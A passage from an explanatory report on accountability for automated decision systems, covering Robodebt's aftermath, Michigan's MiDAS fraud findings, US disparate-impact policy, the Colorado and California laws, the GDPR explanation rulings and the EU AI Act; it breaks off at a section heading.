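The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several addressed how officials had kept legal problems hidden. For example, the commission recommended that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether they need legislation, and that the appeals tribunal's successor publish its significant benefit decisions. For automated decisions, it recommended plain explanations and a clear route to review. It also wanted the rules published so that independent experts could examine them; an expert who saw the averaging rule could have found the fault with arithmetic.

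### The anti-corruption investigation

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which announced in June 2024 that it would not investigate. The NACC reversed this decision after the official who oversees it criticised how the decision was made, and it began investigating in April 2025.

The NACC published its findings on 11 March 2026, concluding that two of the six had engaged in "serious corrupt conduct" (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports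 that she concealed legal advice that the scheme was unlawful. If the Ombudsman had seen that advice, the scheme might have ended more than two years earlier.

The NACC did not refer either of them to prosecutors. It had questioned more than 40 witnesses, but criminal courts can't use key admissions made during its investigation, and it thought the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt (National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*).

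The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, according to the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2026). Monash Lens reports that the NACC cleared Morrison because he was entitled to rely on departmental advice. Holmes had said he was not entitled to rely on the new version of that advice without asking about it. The two conclusions are compatible because Holmes judged whether Morrison had done his job as a minister, while the NACC judged whether he was corrupt.

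### Two settlements

The government settled the first class action in November 2020 without admitting liability. It paid about A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunding the money it had collected and cancelling the remaining debts.

The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew, or did not care, that their actions were unlawful and would probably cause harm. Two members of the original class action sought to reopen the settlement in September 2024. The government agreed to a new one in 2025, and Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. Because the case settled, no court has ruled on the misfeasance claim, although Beach thought it was stronger for the period after the start of 2017.

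The new settlement provides up to A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered for a share. Those who repaid an averaged debt can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without further evidence, unless they had owed at least as much as the government collected. People who had owed that much, and people from whom the government collected nothing, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone harmed more seriously can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Some relatives of people whose deaths were partly caused by a debt can also claim.

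The fund could pay an average of about A$3,500 per registered person after A$35 million goes to the company that financed part of the litigation. That company has appealed over its payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

This settlement has a weakness: people must register to be paid, so those who don't answer a letter again lose money. Even if everyone who registered had an averaged debt, they would make up less than a third of the 433,000 people with such debts. The first settlement paid people without requiring them to register, and objectors told the court that many poor or vulnerable people would not realise they now had to register.

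The scheme's administrator expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual assessments in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The government has also promised to exempt the payments from income tests, which could otherwise have reduced the benefits of people still receiving them.

### MiDAS in Michigan

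Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system checked unemployment claims, including some that were several years old, for differences between what claimants and employers had reported.

When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a short multiple-choice questionnaire. One question asked whether they had intentionally provided false information to obtain benefits, but the form did not explain why they were under suspicion. Claimants had ten days to reply. If they did not, or if the software classed their answers as unsatisfactory, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work.

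People who later sued said MiDAS used a rule much like Robodebt's, spreading a person's earnings evenly over the 13 weeks of a quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 every week, so their truthful statement that they had no earnings after losing the job would look false.

Michigan's penalties were among the harshest in the United States. A person found to have committed fraud could have to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of four times that amount and 12% interest. For $3,000 in benefits, that came to $15,000 before interest. The state collected the money by seizing tax refunds and taking part of people's wages.

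In 2017, the agency finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015:

| | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 findings were therefore wrong. An earlier review of 22,427 automated findings had put the error rate at 93%. Findings with human involvement were wrong far less often, but their 44% error rate is still very bad for accusations of fraud, and the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

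The questionnaire helps to explain how the error rate could be so high. In a hypothetical example, MiDAS sends it to 1,000 people, 150 of whom committed fraud, and 60% of both the guilty and the innocent fail to reply. MiDAS would then find that 90 guilty people and 510 innocent ones committed fraud, so 85% of its findings would be wrong. If guilty and innocent people are equally likely to miss the deadline, failing to reply is no evidence of fraud, and the findings will be wrong as often as the original suspicions were.

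Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two databases can't establish. An employer may have entered the wrong date, or a claimant may have misunderstood a question.

### The lawsuits over MiDAS

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in 2015 and eventually refunded about $21 million. Also in 2015, Grant Bauserman and others sued the state for the harm the seizures had caused. The state argued that they had sued too late because the filing period began with the fraud notices. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court held that the period began when the state took their money. In 2022, it held that they could seek damages for a violation of their due process rights under the state constitution. Michigan agreed to pay $20 million that October.

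A separate federal lawsuit named agency officials and three companies that had worked on the system, FAST Enterprises, SAS and CSG Government Solutions. In 2019, a federal appeals court refused, at that early stage, to give the officials immunity from the claim that they had denied people due process. The right to notice and a hearing before the state takes someone's property was well established, and using software to take it did not make that right less clear.

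### Whether this was bias

Robodebt was biased in the statistical sense, because averaging consistently overstated the earnings of people who had worked for part of the year and claimed benefits for the rest. Many of them had low incomes and casual or seasonal work, which left them with little money to spare and many payslips to find. Few of the findings about either system concern race or sex. Some groups may well have suffered more than others, since irregular work is more common in some groups, but the debts could be proved unlawful and the fraud findings false without showing this.

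An audit that only compared groups could have missed the whole problem. Suppose that an agency checks 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and sends debt notices to 300 of each. In each group, 60 people owe money and 240 do not, and nobody else owes anything. (These figures are also invented.)

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share who receive a notice | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 26% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 0% |
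| Positive predictive value | 20% | 20% |

This system satisfies statistical parity, equal error rates and predictive parity, yet 80% of its accusations are false. Strict calibration would reveal the fault, because the system treats each debt as certain when the chance that it exists is only one in five. A weaker form of calibration, which only requires notices to be equally likely to be correct for men and women, would not reveal it.

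An auditor could instead compare people with steady and irregular earnings, and would find a large gap. But they would think to make that comparison only if they already suspected income averaging, and then they could just read the rule. The gap would also be hard to use in a discrimination claim, because discrimination law does not usually protect people on the basis of irregular income.

If the false positive rates differed, the agency could equalise them by sending more false notices to the group that had received fewer. In Michigan and Australia, the more urgent questions were whether the accusations were true and whether the law allowed the agencies to make them that way. This fits Narayanan's argument that fairness depends on the whole decision-making process.

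Comparing groups is still worthwhile, because an accurate average can hide a high error rate for a minority, as it did with face recognition. But it makes sense only if someone also checks how often the system is wrong about anyone. For MiDAS, that check would have taken little work. At the error rate the state later found, an official who properly investigated 20 randomly chosen automatic fraud findings would probably have found about 17 to be wrong.

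## What the law requires of automated decisions

Much of the law on automated decisions was not written with software in mind, including the benefits law that Robodebt broke and the due process clause behind the MiDAS lawsuits. American law mostly concerns whether a decision discriminated. European law and some newer U.S. state laws also let people find out how software affected a decision and ask a person to reconsider it. Starting in December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require developers to test their software for bias before anyone uses it.

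### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Disparate-impact liability dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power had openly kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. When that became illegal, it required a high-school diploma and two aptitude tests for the better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. Duke Power lost, although the courts did not find that it intended to discriminate. Courts later recognised such claims in housing and credit, and Congress wrote them into Title VII, the employment discrimination law, in 1991, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

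On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argued that this liability violates the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment because it pushes organisations to rebalance their results by race. The order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. It also directed them to ask courts to lift existing orders won on this theory, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*.

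A president can't repeal a statute but can set federal agencies' priorities. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to close almost all pending charges based solely on disparate impact by 30 September 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact, including the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that employers who can be liable for unequal results alone, whatever their intent, will protect themselves by making decisions with race in mind, and that the government would then be pressing them to discriminate. The office called this a "qualified racial-proportionality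 mandate", according to the extracts in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026).

The office did not reject disparate impact entirely. It would keep it as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent, with three limits:

- An employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and high-school graduation requirements are related to the job.
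- A claimant must show that the particular practice caused the disparity, and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not.
- A claimant must also identify an available alternative that would serve the employer equally well and produce a smaller disparity.

The requirement to identify an alternative resembles the existing third step of a disparate-impact claim, but the limit on what employers must prove is a much larger change. Title VII requires "business necessity", and a practice can be convenient without being necessary. The presumption also covers diplomas and aptitude tests, the requirements at issue in *Griggs*, so Duke Power might well have won under this standard.

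The causation rule would be particularly hard on people rejected by software. Crowell & Moring notes that claimants would have to meet it from their first filing, before the employer has disclosed any records. At that point, an applicant rarely knows whether any software feature scored her, or which one.

Lawyers disagree about whom the opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* argues that it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) considers it binding on all federal agencies. Either way, the opinion doesn't bind courts or amend Title VII. The guidelines also remain in place until the government formally withdraws them or a court strikes them down.

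Workers can still bring private claims, because they sue under the statute. The opinion also doesn't cover the age and disability claims in *Mobley v. Workday*, which rest on other statutes. State claims survive because the opinion interprets a federal law and doesn't change state law. But the executive order also told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) expect the opinion to support a future effort to have the Supreme Court reconsider *Griggs*.

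In practice, a worker loses the help of an agency that could investigate at public expense. Crowell & Moring expects the EEOC to respond to such complaints by immediately issuing a letter allowing the worker to sue.

### Whether unintended discrimination should be unlawful

Disparate-impact liability can lead an employer that worries only about group results to treat individuals unfairly because of their race, as its critics point out. New Haven, Connecticut, for example, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better and the city feared a lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against candidates who had passed by discarding the results.

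The argument for liability without intent is that intent is hard to prove and, with software, often absent, as it seems to have been with Amazon's tool and the hospital algorithm. If only intentional discrimination were unlawful, an employer could learn that its software rejected Black women more often for no good reason and keep using it, as long as it had not chosen the software for that purpose.

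Employers that use software also have an option that New Haven didn't have. Several models are often about equally accurate, so a developer can choose the one with the smallest disparity before scoring any applicants, and nobody loses a result they have already earned. The Office of Legal Counsel might still object, since the developer would be choosing a model partly because of its racial results. But that choice is very different from a quota, and an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity suggests that some of the original disparity served no business purpose.

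The older rules were expensive to follow. One objection in the opinion is that an employer had to meet between 19 and 34 "essential" criteria, depending on the type of study, to prove that a test was valid. Simplifying the rules would be reasonable, but presuming that common tests are job-related goes much further, because it removes a reason for employers to find out whether their tools work. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients were asking for broad audits of their employment practices. The EEOC has also proposed to stop collecting companies' workforce data on race and sex, which both sides use in these lawsuits.

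### The Apple Card inquiry

Large differences in individual outcomes do not necessarily mean that an algorithm discriminates. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property together. Customer service could not explain the difference, and he accused the algorithm of sex discrimination. A co-founder of Apple replied that he, too, had received much better terms than his wife. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the limits, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

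New York's financial regulator investigated the bank under both theories of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. It examined the bank's policies, interviewed people who had complained and analysed applications from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers. It used regression to compare applicants with equivalent credit characteristics and found that men and women had similar outcomes. The bank could also explain its decision about each person who had complained to the regulator by citing lawful factors such as income, debt and missed payments.

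According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), many of these couples wrongly believed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same credit terms. Their individual credit records usually differed. Sometimes only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. Apple Card also did not let customers add a spouse to their account, so each spouse had to apply alone.

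The inquiry is good evidence that the bank did not treat women worse than men with similar records. It is weaker evidence on whether those records were a fair basis for lending. If a couple puts only the husband's name on the mortgage, their payments improve only his credit history. The regulator acknowledged that lawful credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination. Payday lenders, for example, usually don't report loans that people repay, but unpaid payday loans often appear on credit reports. The regulator published no figures from its regression, so outsiders can't tell how similar the outcomes for men and women were.

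It did criticise the bank's customer service. Federal law required the bank to explain a refusal of credit but not a low limit, and customers initially had to wait six months to appeal. A prompt explanation would probably have prevented much of the dispute.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado first tried to prevent discrimination directly, then settled mainly for requiring explanations and appeals. Its AI Act of May 2024 would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and mandated annual impact assessments. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The act never took effect.

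On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and two weeks later the federal government moved to join the case. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violates the Constitution's equal protection clause by making companies prevent unintended disparities. It also objected that the law exempted discrimination intended to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. On 27 April, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

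Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. It drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to software that materially influences decisions in fields such as employment, housing, lending and public benefits. A deployer will have to do the following:

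1. Before using the software, tell people that it will play a part in the decision. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. Within 30 days of refusing someone or giving them materially worse terms, describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The deployer must also explain how to find out the software's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.
3. On request, explain how to correct factual errors and offer "meaningful human review", as far as this is commercially reasonable.

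The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, consider the underlying evidence, and not simply default to the software's output. These are sensible safeguards against automation bias, but the right to correct errors doesn't extend to predictions or scores. A rejected applicant could correct a wrong employment date but could not demand a different score on the grounds that the model gave a career break too much weight.

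Developers must tell deployers about the software's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. Colorado's existing discrimination laws still apply, and courts must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. The law also voids most contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the attorney general's department would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. That suggests the legislature doesn't expect many investigations.

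Several systems like those behind earlier scandals would fall outside the law. It doesn't cover criminal sentencing, so COMPAS would be exempt. It excludes advertising and most decisions by hospitals and health insurers. It also excludes fraud prevention, which might exempt a system like MiDAS.

The start date is uncertain in practice. The law requires the attorney general to adopt detailed rules by 1 January, but the rules were still an interim draft at a public hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

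The April court order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, so it could delay enforcement beyond January. But the replacement law may have removed the reason for the lawsuit. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that legislators dropped many of the provisions xAI had challenged.

### California and Illinois

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them with Colorado's law:

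| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Deployers of any size, including non-profits | Businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds |
| Software covered | Software that materially influences a decision | Software that makes a decision without human involvement |
| Notice beforehand | A general public notice is enough | A detailed notice, including how to opt out |
| After the decision | An explanation of a bad outcome, correction of errors and human review | Access to the output and how the software produced it |
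| Avoiding the software | No right to opt out | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |

Suppose a recruiter reads a program's ranking of applicants and rejects the bottom half. Colorado's law would apply because the ranking affected the result. California's rules would not apply if the recruiter knew how to interpret the ranking, analysed it along with other relevant information, and had authority to overrule it. Employers can therefore avoid California's rules by adding a reviewer who meets these conditions, though regulators may find it hard to distinguish such a reviewer from someone who approves whatever the software recommends.

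Where California's rules apply, they give people stronger rights. But employers don't have to offer an opt-out or appeal for software used only to assess applicants' ability, as long as it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A rejected applicant would struggle to know whether an employer met those conditions.

Illinois law is closer to the approach Colorado abandoned. Since January 2026, it has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit but no particular result.

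### Automated decisions under the GDPR

European discrimination law also protects only certain traits. Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that software could disadvantage people through new categories that don't correlate with any protected trait. Data protection law can help in such cases because it applies to all personal data, whatever group a person belongs to.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatic refusal of an online loan application is one of the regulation's examples.

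The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When relying on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must also lay down suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health.

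The word "solely" seemed to leave a large loophole. A company that calculates a score could say the bank makes the decision, while the bank could say an employee does. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it gave her only a general outline and claimed the weights were a trade secret.

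The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the borrower would have to ask the bank for an explanation it did not have, and the agency that had one would not be required to give it to her.

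The ruling could apply well beyond credit. For example, an employer that rejects nearly everyone who gets a low score from a hiring program also relies heavily on that score. It is less clear whether the ruling covers welfare models like Rotterdam's, because a court would first have to decide whether being selected for an investigation affects someone significantly enough. The Dutch judgment against SyRI relied instead on the human right to private life.

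### The right to explanation

The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, scholars disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the decision in a person's own case. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the regulation would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that this right came from the regulation's preamble, which is not binding. They read the binding articles as requiring only a general description of how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed. They argued that information is hardly meaningful if it doesn't help a person contest the decision.

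The Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. Dun & Bradstreet could instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

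In an invented case, a useful explanation might be: "You scored 48 and needed 55. Without the unpaid bill recorded in March, you would have scored 57." The customer could then check whether the bill was hers. She still would not know why one unpaid bill lowered her score by nine points, or whether people who miss one bill are much less likely to pay for a phone.

Companies can't refuse to give such explanations merely by claiming a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. Eric Loomis did not get this kind of review of the COMPAS formula.

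However, an explanation of a single decision is a poor way to discover bias against a group. To find it, someone with access to many people's records has to compare how the system treats each group.

### The AI Act's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act puts much of that work on developers. It lists uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits, and some policing and court work. Zuiderveen Borgesius had argued that AI was too varied for a single set of rules and needed rules for particular sectors. The Act partly meets this objection by listing specific uses, but it applies much the same duties to all of them.

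Before selling a high-risk system, its developer will have to:

- identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and check them for biases likely to cause discrimination;
- test the system's accuracy and document how it works;
- make it keep logs, and design it so that people can supervise and override it.

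For most of the listed uses, developers will assess their own compliance, so much will depend on whether regulators check their work.

Deployers will have to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that use credit scores, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The Act requires the people overseeing a system to be aware of automation bias. For face recognition searches, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That is weaker than Detroit's rule requiring independent evidence, because the same resemblance can mislead both people.

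The Act also has its own right to explanation. For most kinds of high-risk system, people significantly affected by a decision based on the system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right applies even when a person made the final decision.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The European Commission had sought a delay because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. Systems already in use will generally be exempt unless their design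 changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must eventually comply.

Even then, the Act may not cover another scheme like Robodebt. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and averaging a year's income is that kind of rule. Under the GDPR, a fully automated debt notice could count as an automated decision however simple the calculation.

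## Who was held accountable, and who should be

Most of the laws that now require explanations or bias tests came too late to help the people in these cases. The table shows how each case came to light and who was held accountable.

| Case | How the harm arose | Who found it | What access they had | Who paid or resigned | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | More false alarms for Black defendants, who had a higher recorded rearrest rate | Reporters | Scores and court records, but not the formula | Nobody | Wisconsin judges get a written warning with the score |
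| Hospital algorithm | It predicted cost instead of illness | Outside researchers | Inputs, scores, costs and medical records | Nobody | The manufacturer tested a better label |
| Facebook housing ads | Delivery followed predicted clicks | Outside researchers | Their own test ads | Meta paid $115,054 | Meta built a system to even out audiences |
| Face recognition in Detroit | Police based a line-up on a false match | The arrested man and his lawyers | Records of the investigation | The city paid $300,000 | New rules for line-ups and warrants |
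| Amazon's CV screener | It copied past selections | Amazon's staff | Everything | Nobody | Amazon abandoned it |
| Workday | Disputed, with no ruling yet | Rejected applicants | Their own rejections, then some court disclosure | Nobody so far | A court held that a vendor can be an employer's agent |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Officials reclaimed whole benefits over small faults, and used nationality to choose whom to check | Parents, the ombudsman, the data regulator and parliament | Internal files | The cabinet resigned and the state paid compensation | The highest benefits court dropped its all-or-nothing reading |
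| Rotterdam | The model learned from unrepresentative investigations | The city, then reporters | The model, code and training records | Nobody | The city suspended the model |
| Amsterdam | The pilot wrongly flagged some groups more often | The city | Everything | Nobody | The city stopped the pilot |
| Robodebt | Averaged income produced false debts | Government lawyers, then academics, a tribunal and the courts | The rule itself | The government paid two settlements | The scheme ended |
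| MiDAS | Software treated mismatches and silence as fraud | Claimants and the agency's own review | Case files | The state paid $20 million, plus refunds | Automatic fraud findings ended |

The hospital researchers could explain the bias they found because they had much more access than ProPublica, but even full access didn't guarantee that anyone would act. Amazon, Rotterdam and Amsterdam found faults in their own systems and stopped using them. Australian officials went ahead with Robodebt despite legal warnings. The money at stake may partly explain the difference, since the Australian government expected to save far more than Amsterdam did.

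The largest payments went to people whom a government had wrongly accused or charged, most of whom did not have to prove discrimination. Someone billed for a false debt has a letter stating the sum and date, but a woman who was never shown a job ad has no document to take to a lawyer. Taxpayers funded nearly all of this compensation. Meta is the only company in the table that paid anything, and it paid less than half of what Detroit paid one man.

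*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) calls people liable if they must compensate victims, and accountable if they must answer for harm they are to blame for. It adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which a person is accountable to a forum, such as a court or parliament, that can demand an explanation and may impose a penalty. Meta paid under a settlement reached before any court had examined how it delivered ads. Australia's Royal Commission made ministers and officials explain themselves, but the anti-corruption commission that followed referred nobody to prosecutors.

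### Nissenbaum's four obstacles

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four obstacles to accountability for harm involving computers: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability.

"Many hands" means that so many people contribute to a system that nobody can tell who is to blame when it fails. In the Workday case, for example, two companies built the disputed features and trained them on different data, and each employer decided which to switch on. Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning involves more people, because one group may define the task, another choose the data, and others train, select and monitor the model. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model that another company trained. But Cooper and colleagues consider tracing the resulting harm a technical challenge that people can overcome. Robodebt also involved many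 people, but because inquiries had the power to compel evidence, they were able to trace how a legal warning disappeared before the plan reached Cabinet.

Nissenbaum's second obstacle is the habit of accepting bugs as inevitable. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, since every statistical model makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector with a promised accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its developers can dismiss each missed tumour as an expected error, even though people decided that 94% was good enough. False matches in face recognition can be excused in the same way. The failures of Robodebt and the hospital algorithm, however, were the result of bad decisions rather than bugs. Officials chose averaging for Robodebt, and the hospital algorithm predicted cost as its developer intended.

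People can also blame the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues say Northpointe did something similar when it attributed the disparity in COMPAS to the conflict between definitions of fairness. The comparison is a little unfair to Northpointe, since the conflict is real and no developer could have removed it. But the conflict did not require anyone to treat arrests as crimes or to use the score in sentencing. The Dutch scandal is a better example of blaming the computer, since the debts blamed on an algorithm came from a harsh reading of the law, though the people blaming it were mostly commentators.

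Companies and agencies in these cases more often blamed a person. UnitedHealth stressed the doctor's expertise, Workday says employers control hiring, and Facebook once argued that advertisers were wholly responsible for their ads. Narayanan describes vendors who sell a tool by promising full automation and then, when the tool fails, point to fine print that requires a human to make the final decision.

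The last obstacle is that companies claim strong property rights in their software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. COMPAS is the clearest example, because Northpointe kept its formula secret and paid nothing. But the Dutch state justified the secrecy around SyRI by saying that people might otherwise evade detection, which has nothing to do with property rights. The Australian government was fully liable for Robodebt, yet the scheme ran for more than four years. The prospect of compensation did little to deter officials who would not be paying it themselves.

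### Developer or deployer

A developer knows the most about its system and can repair it for every customer at once. When the hospital algorithm's manufacturer tried a new label, the results improved across its national data, which no single hospital could have achieved. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent a harm, so that party would have to pay even if nobody proved it was at fault. Victims would no longer bear the loss just because so many people were involved that the cause was hard to trace.

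But a developer doesn't control how customers use its product. Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing, but a court used it for that. If a face recognition company had to pay $300,000 for every wrongful arrest that followed a false match, it would have a strong reason to set a stricter threshold and turn away police departments that skip basic checks. But if the police no longer had to pay, they would have less reason to check an alibi. Strict liability also works poorly where the loss is uncertain. A rejected job applicant can rarely show that she would otherwise have been hired, even if the software was plainly biased.

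The deployer chooses whether to use the software, where to set the threshold and what happens to people who score above it. It also gets the savings. Deployers can test a system and reject it, as Amsterdam did. But many know little about what they have bought. If deployers alone were responsible, a developer that knew its model was biased could profit from keeping quiet.

A person harmed by an automated decision is usually better off pursuing the deployer before the developer, because she knows who arrested her or refused her a loan but probably doesn't know who trained the model. The deployer can then try to recover the developer's share of the damages. Advertising is an exception because the platform holds the evidence.

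### The official who signs

When an institution is held responsible, the people who ran it may face few consequences. The Dutch finance ministry, for example, paid its data protection fine out of public funds. An official who must personally justify a decision has more reason to look at the evidence, and can sometimes prevent the harm altogether. The Detroit detective could have done so by checking where Robert Williams was.

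Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, but the managers had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters, and the designers had not given the operators the reading they needed.

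Rules can shift blame for an automated system's failures onto its human operator. Under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Long periods of automation make pilots less alert and less practised, but if a pilot fails to recover the plane after a sudden handover, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly. A caseworker whose job is to approve hundreds of software recommendations a day could be blamed for the software's errors in the same way.

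A fair test of an official's responsibility is whether they had the information, time and authority to decide differently. The Detroit detective had all three. Dutch officials reviewing childcare applications worked with unexplained scores and very strict rules, so they had some choice, but much less than the people who designed the process.

Frontline workers took little of the public blame in these cases. Elish expects them to be blamed more just after a dramatic accident, before anyone has investigated. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Most of the scandals in the table also emerged slowly, which may have protected frontline staff from blame.

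### The legislature

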